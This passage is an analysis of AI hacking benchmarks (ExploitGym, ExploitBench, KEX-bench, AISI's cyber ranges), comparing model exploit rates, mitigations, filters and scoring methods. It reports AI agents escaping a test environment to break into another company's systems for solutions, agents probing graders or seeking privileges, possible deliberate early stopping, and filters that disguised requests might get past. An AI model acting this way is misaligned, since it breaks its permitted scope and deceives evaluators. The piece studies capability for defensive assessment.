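But luck probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because the results differ so much between models and targets. On V8, 45% of Mythos Preview's exploits survived the mitigations, compared with 11% of GPT-5.5's. On the kernel, 8 of GPT-5.5's 22 exploits survived, as did 3 of Mythos Preview's 12. The four weakest models succeeded 38 times in total with the mitigations off and never with them on.

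Wang and colleagues conclude that current mitigations stop most of these exploits but are probably not enough by themselves against AI attackers. The results support both claims for the software tested. They are weaker evidence about complete products, because the V8 tasks attack the engine alone rather than a whole browser, and the benchmark includes no Windows, iOS or Android targets.

### Two hours, one attempt

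The time limit affected some models more than others. GLM-5.1 used an average of 118 of its 120 minutes per task, so it was nearly always still working when time ran out. Its agent sent the model about two requests a minute, while GPT-5.5's sent more than five. Slow servers may therefore explain part of GLM-5.1's poor result.

More time would also have helped the leading models. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues tested only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with the six-hour limit, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 would have narrowed the gap.

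Each model also had only one attempt at each task. More attempts would probably have raised the totals. In Jang and colleagues' Linux tests, five runs together solved far more tasks than any single run.

Mythos Preview also had an additional file of instructions, according to Wang and colleagues, although Cheng and colleagues write that all models ran with identical prompts. Wang and colleagues do not report a run without the file, so its effect is unknown. It seems unlikely to explain a tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, but it could have contributed to the much smaller lead over GPT-5.5.

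A count of successes also leaves out their cost. The average cost per task implies that GPT-5.5's full run cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 per successful exploit. Opus 4.6 cost about $1,300 per exploit and Opus 4.7 about $440, a third as much, because Opus 4.7 stopped so quickly on most tasks. Someone paying for the attempts might prefer Opus 4.7, even though it ranks lower on the leaderboard. The paper gives no costs for Mythos Preview.

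### Refusals and filters

A model can fail because it declines to try. To discourage hacking, AI companies train models to refuse some requests and run separate filters that block requests or answers. Wang and colleagues tested the models under special access programmes that removed the filters but left the trained refusals in place.

Explicit refusals made little difference to the scores. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. At its usual success rate, GPT-5.4 would have gained about two exploits by attempting those 36. Even if it had solved them all, its total of 90 would have been well below GPT-5.5's 120. Half-hearted attempts are harder to detect than refusals, because a model that stops early, saying a flaw "looks unexploitable", could be misjudging the flaw or avoiding the work.

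The filters had a far greater effect, cutting GPT-5.5's exploits from 120 to none. In 88% of tasks, they stopped the model before it used any tools. In the remaining tasks, it made about four requests on average and never got beyond looking around. But an attacker would try to disguise the request, so this is weak evidence of how well the filters would work in practice.

Trained refusals can matter much more on other tests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and only 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95%. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but OpenAI had trained it both to refuse less and to write better exploits. Either change could raise its score, so comparisons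 like this one should report refusals separately.

### No answer key

Apart from the kernelCTF tasks, most of the benchmark has no reference exploit. Writing one for every flaw would take experts an enormous amount of work, and for many flaws it may be impossible. Models cannot memorise solutions that have not been published, but when an agent fails a task, nobody can tell whether the task was too hard for it or impossible to solve.

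Between them, the models exploited 190 of the flaws in the two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239, or 27% of the benchmark. At least 239 flaws are therefore exploitable with the mitigations off. The developers' estimate implies that about 584 are, which leaves about 345 that they believe are exploitable but no model exploited in these experiments.

This uncertainty affects absolute success rates more than rankings. An impossible task counts against every model equally, so it cannot put a worse model ahead of a better one. But it lowers every model's success rate, so a low score is weak evidence of how safe the unexploited flaws are.

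### Scores since May

Later scores are much higher, but they do not form a single series:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

In OpenAI's June figures, as reported in The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet*, GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, almost twice its May score. CyberMaterial attributes the 25.95% to an earlier preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber instead. The Executive Brief is probably right, because both outlets report that the model with this score also scored 81.8% on CyberGym, which is GPT-5.5's published score there. If so, the test conditions must have changed between May and June, perhaps through a longer time limit or more reasoning. OpenAI later reported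 that three GPT-5.6 models all improved on ExploitGym when they reasoned for longer.

The scale seems to have shifted again by August. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested on ExploitGym had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems to obtain the solutions. In August, OpenAI said it had moved ExploitGym to a new internal version in more secure, closely monitored environments. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on the new version and beat GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had scored 39.5% in June. The new version must therefore give lower scores, and comparing the published numbers directly would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse over the summer.

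The November figures, from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), are a safer comparison because OpenAI published them side by side. In those figures, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 50% more flaws than its predecessor.

Other developers' results raise the same problem. In *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports that MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, a security model built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 211 tasks, nearly 60% more than its base model. That is more than Mythos Preview's 157. But the outlet gives the success rate as 24.3%, which implies about 868 tasks instead of 898, so the two models were not tested on exactly the same set of tasks.

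GPT-6 Cyber's score may be closer to the maximum than it looks. If the developers' estimate of the share of exploitable flaws also holds for OpenAI's version, and the mitigations were off, then its score of 48.5% on all the flaws means it exploited between 69 and 81% of the exploitable ones.

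## ExploitBench and KEX-bench: scoring exploits by stages

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial success, so an agent that nearly built an exploit scores the same as one that made no progress. ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in the same month, records how far each agent got. Brumley had also worked on AEG, which counted only exploits that opened a shell.

Each of the 41 tasks is based on a known flaw in V8. The agent receives V8's source code from just before the flaw was patched, the patch itself, and a short description. The agent attacks a standard build with the same mitigations that protect Chrome's users. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, which gives some idea of how hard the tasks are.

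### Sixteen abilities in five tiers

Lee and Brumley divide the path from a flaw to an attack into 16 abilities, and a program checks each one automatically:

| Tier | Abilities | What the agent has to do | How the program checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Run the code that the patch changed | Records which code ran |
| Triggering | 3 | Make the flawed version misbehave | Compares the flawed and repaired versions |
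| Primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | Locate, forge, read or change data in V8's walled-off memory | Uses fresh random values placed there |
| Primitives outside the sandbox | 5 | Locate, read or change memory elsewhere in the process | Uses fresh random values placed there |
| Full control | 2 | Choose which instruction runs next, and run its own code | Sets a fresh random destination and a fresh random task |

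The random values change every time because an agent could otherwise copy a fixed answer from an earlier run or a published exploit. For the photo viewer, a check might put a new number in private memory and count the ability only if the attacker's image made the viewer reveal it. The program tests each submission three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and the ability has to work in all three tests.

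This rule is less strict than it sounds, because agents can submit as often as they like. A primitive that works half the time would pass all three tests in one submission out of eight, but an agent that submitted it ten times would have a 74% chance of passing at least once. An agent can also earn credit for different abilities with different programs, so credit for both reading and writing memory doesn't show that it could do both in one attack. The best evidence that the abilities work together is that the agent runs its own code.

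### Where each model stopped

Every model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. The table counts the flaws on which at least one run reached each stage:

| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
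| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Running the flawed code is weak evidence of a model's skill, because the patch shows where that code is. Many patches also include a test that earns credit for one of the lower abilities. Models begin to differ at triggering the flaw, and the differences grow at later stages. Of the eight publicly available models, four built primitives inside the sandbox on ten or more flaws, but only GPT-5.5 got outside it.

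Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such barrier, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it escaped the sandbox. It had built primitives inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, so the sandbox stopped it on the other 14.

The type of flaw also mattered for the public models, which did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. They did worse on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, where an agent has to work out how several rounds of optimization affect one another. Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of flaw hardly mattered for Mythos Preview. Its 18 successes included six on WebAssembly flaws and three on compiler flaws. The other nine come from an older set that Lee and Brumley do not break down by type, so their conclusion is hard to check.

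More turns might have helped some models, though Lee and Brumley doubt it because failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left instead of clustering at the limit. That is reasonable evidence, although a model can also give up on a flaw that it could have exploited. They also argue that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but their own figures don't support this. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it averaged 139 turns to build its first primitive inside the sandbox and 206 to build one outside.

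Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read Mythos Preview's transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* quotes him as saying the model works like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. In one case, it carried out a plan that Lee and another exploit writer had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. This suggests that the model was not just repeating published exploits.

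### Reminders and developers' own tools

The main results come from bare models, all run with the same simple scaffold. Lee and Brumley repeated the tests with automatic reminders, which the scaffold sent when an agent had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three quarters of its turns, or tried to stop early.

The reminders helped GPT-5.5 build primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it got outside the sandbox on one instead of two. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox on 8 flaws instead of 16. Part of that drop was probably technical, because connection failures that ended a run early became about three times as common. Gemini also ran the flawed code on fewer flaws, 29 instead of 40, which is very unlikely to mean that it had become worse at reading a patch.

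Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws with reminders and 18 without them, a difference that could easily be luck. Cheng and colleagues report that the two set-ups together cover 21 flaws, so five were exploited only without reminders and three only with them. No person was involved in the reminders and neither set-up reached 21 alone, so The Decoder is wrong to describe the reminders as human hints and to credit all 21 successes to the runs that had them.

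Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. With Codex, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 flaws and ran its own code on one, at about $10 per run instead of $51. Their leaderboard later added a second success, achieved with both Codex and reminders. A developer's scaffold can make a model much cheaper to use and slightly more capable, but here it closed very little of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

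### Why 157 to 120 became 18 to 0

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look fairly similar on ExploitGym but far apart on ExploitBench. Most of the disagreement disappears when the comparison uses the same target and the same mitigations:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, all targets, mitigations off | 157 | 120 |
| ExploitGym, V8 only, mitigations off | 38 | 27 |
| ExploitGym, V8 only, mitigations on | 17 | 3 |
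| ExploitBench, V8 only, mitigations on | 18 | 0 |

Restricting ExploitGym to V8 hardly changes the ratio between the models, but switching the mitigations on raises it from 1.4 to almost 6. GPT-5.5 had three of the 38 successes in the last two rows, all on ExploitGym. Its lack of successes on the other benchmark could be chance. If the benchmarks were equivalent and GPT-5.5's three successes were randomly distributed among the 38, all three would be on ExploitGym about 14% of the time. This calculation is rough because ExploitGym tried the mitigations only on flaws that a model had already exploited without them.

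The pass mark also makes the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look more abrupt than it was. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 showed every ability except running its own code. Mythos Preview already led by 37 to 27 at triggering flaws, and its relative lead grew at later stages, to 35 to 13 for primitives inside the sandbox and 21 to 2 for primitives outside it.

Differences in scaffolding explain little. Both models used their own developers' tools on ExploitGym, but even with Codex, GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code through only two ExploitBench flaws.

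GPT-5.5 might have succeeded more often without the 300-turn limit. In ExploitGym it sent more than five requests a minute, which would allow over 600 within the two-hour time limit. But Mythos Preview usually completed its exploits between turns 110 and 200, so the turn limit did not make the tasks impossible. Mythos Preview, for its part, might have succeeded more often in ExploitGym with more time. In the ExploitBench runs where it escaped the sandbox, it took about 125 minutes on average to do so, slightly longer than ExploitGym allows.

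Safety filters are another possible reason. Lee and Brumley used the public models through their developers' general interfaces, without the special access that Wang and colleagues had. Filters may have interrupted some ExploitBench runs, but GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws, so they can't have blocked it as thoroughly as they did on ExploitGym.

ExploitGym also gives models a crashing input to start from, while ExploitBench gives them a patch. Nobody has tested how much this difference affects each model. The mitigations are the best-supported explanation because ExploitGym shows their effect within a single benchmark.

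They may also explain why other tests found the models close. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites AISI's simulated company network, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Neither test requires an agent to escape a modern browser's sandbox, so treating the two models as similar could be reasonable for someone worried about weakly defended networks but not for a browser maker.

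### What the stages and the checks leave out

Pass-or-fail scoring would have given eight of the nine models zero in ExploitBench's main set-up. Scoring by stages shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of Haiku 4.5 and can reveal progress before the first full exploit. It can also help defenders, who might want to fix a flaw sooner if an agent has already built a primitive from it.

But a single average of the stages can hide the most important difference between agents, which is whether they can run their own code. Suppose Agent A earns the nine lowest abilities on every flaw and never leaves the sandbox. Agent B takes full control on half the flaws, earning all 16 abilities, and earns only the two coverage abilities on the rest. Both average nine abilities out of 16, or 56%, but only Agent B ever runs its own code. The counts for each tier show this difference, so they are more informative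 than the average.

The other main disagreement is about whether a language model should do the grading. Lee and Brumley argue against it, because the model's mistakes and biases become part of the score. A grading program gives the same submission the same result each time, apart from the random values it is designed to vary. A judge's mistakes matter even more when developers use the benchmark to train a model, since that model may learn to exploit them.

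The programmed checks stopped some false successes. An audit of 615 runs found 429 submissions with hardcoded memory addresses, which might have worked once but failed when the layout changed. In another 19 cases, agents tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges. None of these earned credit. But the checks don't rule out memorization, because a model that has learned a general method from a published exploit can still apply it to fresh random values, much as a human expert would.

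A program that confirms code execution also may not confirm which flaw the agent used. Lee and Brumley compare the flawed and repaired versions to check whether the agent triggered the flaw, but they do not describe a rule that a full exploit must fail on the repaired version. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 69 secrets that did not count toward its main score, mostly because it had used some other flaw. It would be safer to use both a program to check what the agent achieved and a judge to check how.

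Lee and Brumley concede that ExploitGym's secret is the better test for counting flaws that allow any kind of code execution. It also works on many kinds of software. ExploitBench covers one target in depth because its checks required about 1,000 lines of code built into V8, and another program would need its own version. The uncertainty is also large, since 18 successes out of 41 is 44%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points.

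In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Brumley warned against extending the findings to other software, saying that attacks on a web application might give different results. ExploitBench also does not cover a complete attack on Chrome. Cheng and colleagues compare its top tier to taking over one browser tab. The benchmark does not test whether an exploit would work reliably on a version the attacker had not practised on.

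Lee and Brumley defend their limit on turns by showing that, among models reaching the same tier, the number of turns differed by at most a factor of about two, while the time taken differed by more than a factor of ten. But the amount of work in a turn also varies, since some models wrote about three times as much per turn as others. An attacker would also care about money. Mythos Preview's bare-model runs cost roughly $25,000 in total, or $1,400 per exploited flaw. GPT-5.5's Codex runs cost about $1,230 and produced one exploit.

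The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the gap by spending more on computing. The similar cost per exploit is weak evidence for this, because GPT-5.5's figure comes from a single success. More runs would mostly go to flaws it had already failed to exploit three times, so each further exploit would probably cost more.

Sources also disagree about who ran the tests. The paper says Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. If so, the winning model's developer ran its tests. The automatic checks and Lee's review of the transcripts make a serious error unlikely, but independent runs would be stronger evidence.

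### Scores since May

Later reports give ExploitBench scores as percentages, which are hard to compare with the count of 18 out of 41. Epoch AI describes the leaderboard's main figure as the average share of the 16 abilities that an agent earned across its runs. The Decoder reported Mythos Preview's average in May as 9.55 abilities, or 60%, but a June copy of the leaderboard shows 68% for the same setup. The two figures must be based on different scales or different runs.

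In June, the software company Vellum listed Claude Mythos 5 at 78.0% and Opus 4.8 at 40.0%, under the label "capture %". Mythos 5 improved greatly on Mythos Preview's 44% if that label means the share of flaws fully exploited, but much less if it means the average share of abilities. Anthropic's safety reports support the ranking but don't show which measure Vellum used. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks overall but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploitation, and later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

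OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September. This should mean the model ran its own code on every flaw at least once, whether the percentage counts abilities or full exploits. It also means the benchmark became saturated within four months.

OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen information about these flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results without production safeguards:

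| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |

OpenAI describes the scores on newer flaws as rates of code execution. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of flaws out of 20, so they are probably averages over repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 78.5% to 11.5% may partly reflect a difference in scoring, because the 78.5% could include credit for partial success.

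Astra's fall is harder to explain that way, since 100% on the original test leaves no room for partial success. Memorization could explain it, but the newer flaws may also be harder, or V8's defences may have improved. The two models kept the same ranking, but the absolute score changed, so 100% on public flaws is a poor predictor of success against new ones.

While working on the newer flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an attack. This would be useful to an attacker, but it makes the result a less exact measure of how well Astra can exploit the assigned flaw.

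### Primitives in the Linux and Windows kernels

ExploitBench covers only V8, so it cannot show whether the same pattern appears in other programs. KEX-bench, which Jang and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether agents can exploit operating-system kernels. It has 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws, half of them in Linux and half in Windows. Each task requires one exploit primitive, such as revealing where the kernel is in memory or writing a chosen value to a chosen address. The agent does not have to combine primitives into a full attack.

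As in ExploitBench, a program checks each result against fresh random targets, and a crash alone is not enough to pass. Jang and colleagues tested the four Linux checks with 108 genuine, fake and faulty submissions, running each three times, and all the results were correct. They tested the Windows check less thoroughly.

Agents received a description of the flaw and its patch. In a second set-up they also received sample code that triggered the flaw. The table shows five of the 11 combinations of agent and model:

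| Agent and model | Linux, no sample (25 tasks) | Linux, with sample (25) | Windows, no sample (20) | Windows, with sample (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, solved 31 of the 45 tasks with sample code. Without sample code, the same agent triggered a fault in the Linux kernel on 21 of 25 tasks and built the required primitive on 14. Codex with GPT-5.4 triggered a fault on 17 but built the primitive on only five. If a crash had counted as success, the gap between the two agents would have been four tasks instead of nine.

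Opus 4.6's results also show how far a primitive can be from a full exploit. The model solved 23 of KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks with sample code but exploited only one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws. The flaws also differed, since a particular primitive was known to be possible for each of KEX-bench's, while many of ExploitGym's may be impossible to exploit. Even so, a high score on primitives is weak evidence that an agent can take over a machine.

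The lower Windows scores do not show that Windows is safer. Agents had the source code for Linux but not for Windows, and they used different analysis tools on each system. Every Windows task also required the agent to write a chosen value to a chosen address, which no Linux task did. Jang and colleagues warn that the effects of these differences can't be separated.

The scaffold made a large difference on Linux. With the same instructions and limits, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 tasks with sample code in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Most of the gap came from tasks that required finding the kernel's location, of which Claude Code solved six and OpenCode none. On the ten tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made about twice as many tool calls but submitted a final answer on only five. On Windows, OpenCode solved six tasks and Claude Code five.

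Repeated attempts helped much more on Linux than on Windows. Over five runs with sample code, Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 21 of the 25 Linux tasks at least once, far more than in any single run. On Windows it solved between three and six tasks per run, but only seven at least once. Luck therefore explains many of the Linux failures, while most of the Windows tasks seem to have been beyond this agent. The best combination had no such repeats, so its score of 31 out of 45 could be unusually high or low.

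The main tests allowed 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 600 for five Windows tasks the agent had failed and told it to persist, it solved one, at call 317. That suggests a higher limit would help occasionally, though the new instructions may have helped too.

KEX-bench also tested models that were already old when it appeared. It did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which had done far better than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ExploitGym's kernel flaws. Its low Windows scores are therefore poor evidence of what the strongest models could do by late 2026.

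## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

ExploitBench and KEX-bench give an agent one flaw in one program, whereas a cyber range gives it a network and a goal. The agent has to work out which machines to attack and in what order. In the photo viewer example, a range would begin roughly where the exploit ended, with the attacker in control of one employee's computer.

Many of the weaknesses along the way come from how systems are set up and used, not from programming mistakes. An administrator may have reused a password, or two systems that are safe separately may be unsafe together. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the security firm XBOW saw the importance of a system's setup when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. The model's results suffered more when it lost access to the running system than when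 it lost the source code, even on tests where the flaw was entirely in the code.

A range attack is also much longer. If an attack takes 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it will finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it will finish 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a rare success common, though these figures are not forecasts, because real agents can retry a step that fails.

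AISI used capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks before it used ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that companies often gave the institute only a short time with a new model before its release, so it chose tests that a computer could run and score. It commissioned its own CTF tasks and later adapted public ones. By February 2025, Ghanem thought such tasks were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network.

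### Counting steps on The Last Ones

AISI scores The Last Ones by the average number of steps a model completes and by how many of its runs reach the end. It plots the step count against tokens used and marks nine milestones between initial reconnaissance and full control of the network.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI reported in April 2026 that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps and no completions. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead therefore came from the three complete runs, which the average alone would not show. The average also counts every step equally, although some are much harder than others.

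Token budgets affect both measures. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, but it ran two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only to 10 million. For several others, it did 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million. Comparisons at 100 million tokens are therefore less certain, and the two older models can be compared fairly with the rest only up to 10 million.

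In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. Chance could explain the improvement, because a gap of at least three completions in either direction would appear about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer version had improved. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs equipment in places like factories and power plants. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A failed run doesn't test the steps after the one where the agent stopped. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed Cooling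 Tower in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had done so before.

Both ranges are small networks without defenders, and in both the agent starts with access to the network.

### The same models on CTF tasks

AISI still uses its CTF suite, which has four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. On the two harder levels, a model can use up to 50 million tokens per task. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

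gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests* gives a slightly lower figure for Mythos Preview, along with scores for two OpenAI models:

| Model | Expert CTF tasks | The Last Ones completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (first version) | 68.6% or 73% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |

The change in AISI's figures for the same model is not explained in the sources. AISI may have used a different set of CTF tasks or repeated some runs. The Decoder, describing AISI's May chart, calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber, though AISI calls it GPT-5.5 in its text. If the chart shows the Cyber model, that might account for the extra completion. Either way, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were too close on both tests to tell which was better.

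GPT-5.4 is more informative because it solved more than half of the expert tasks but never finished the range. Someone who saw only its CTF score might have expected it to complete a network attack at least occasionally. The two stronger models solved about 70% of the expert tasks and completed 20 to 30% of their attacks, even with twice the token budget. CTF scores rank these three models in roughly the right order but greatly overstate how often a model can complete an attack.

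### How long a task can a model finish?

AISI also uses its self-contained tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, a model that completes 80% of 40-minute tasks and half of three-hour tasks has an 80% time horizon of 40 minutes and a 50% time horizon of three hours. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

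AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the human times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. Some tasks that are quick for humans are also hard for models, and some slow ones are easy, so a model with a 16-minute horizon cannot necessarily do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes.

To measure progress, AISI fits a curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

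new horizon = old horizon × 2^(t ÷ d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that d was 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that d had been 4.7 months since late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes if d were 8 months and to 94 minutes if d were 4.7 months.

The February estimate did not depend on any single model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period. Software engineering overlaps with hacking but is a different skill, so METR's results support AISI's figure only somewhat.

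Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat behind the best models of its time, but that could explain only part of the gap.

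AISI did not give a new doubling time because it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were too short to settle the question. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and finding an 80% horizon requires some tasks on which the model succeeds less than 80% of the time. The estimate for the newest models therefore depends on guessing how quickly their success rate would fall on longer tasks.

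AISI limits tokens partly to delay this problem. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But the limit means the results understate what every model can do. They probably also understate the rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

AISI left its ranges out of these estimates because it had only two. The next range, Zero Energy, therefore adds no point to the curve, but it shows what happened when the institute made the test harder.

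### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

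The biggest change from the earlier ranges is that nobody planted a way in. On The Last Ones, the designers knew that a route existed because they had put it there. On Zero Energy, they had tried to leave none, so an agent had to find a weakness that the designers had missed. This also means there was no planned list of steps to count, and AISI's main results are whether a model solved the range, how long it took and what it cost:

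| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that time, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also criticises reports that contrasted the five hours with the five months of human work. People spent those months building the network, so they don't show how long a human team would take to break into it.

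The models could not have memorised a solution, because AISI had never used the range before. AISI says that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

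GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that a range can reveal a large difference between models that separate tasks miss. On Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. The true difference may be smaller, since a pass-or-fail result hides partial progress, and AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

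Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network reliably. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the designers of this one may have overlooked a weakness that most companies would have fixed. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. It has not yet published results for models from other companies, so the published results don't show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic.

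### Which way the caveats push the result

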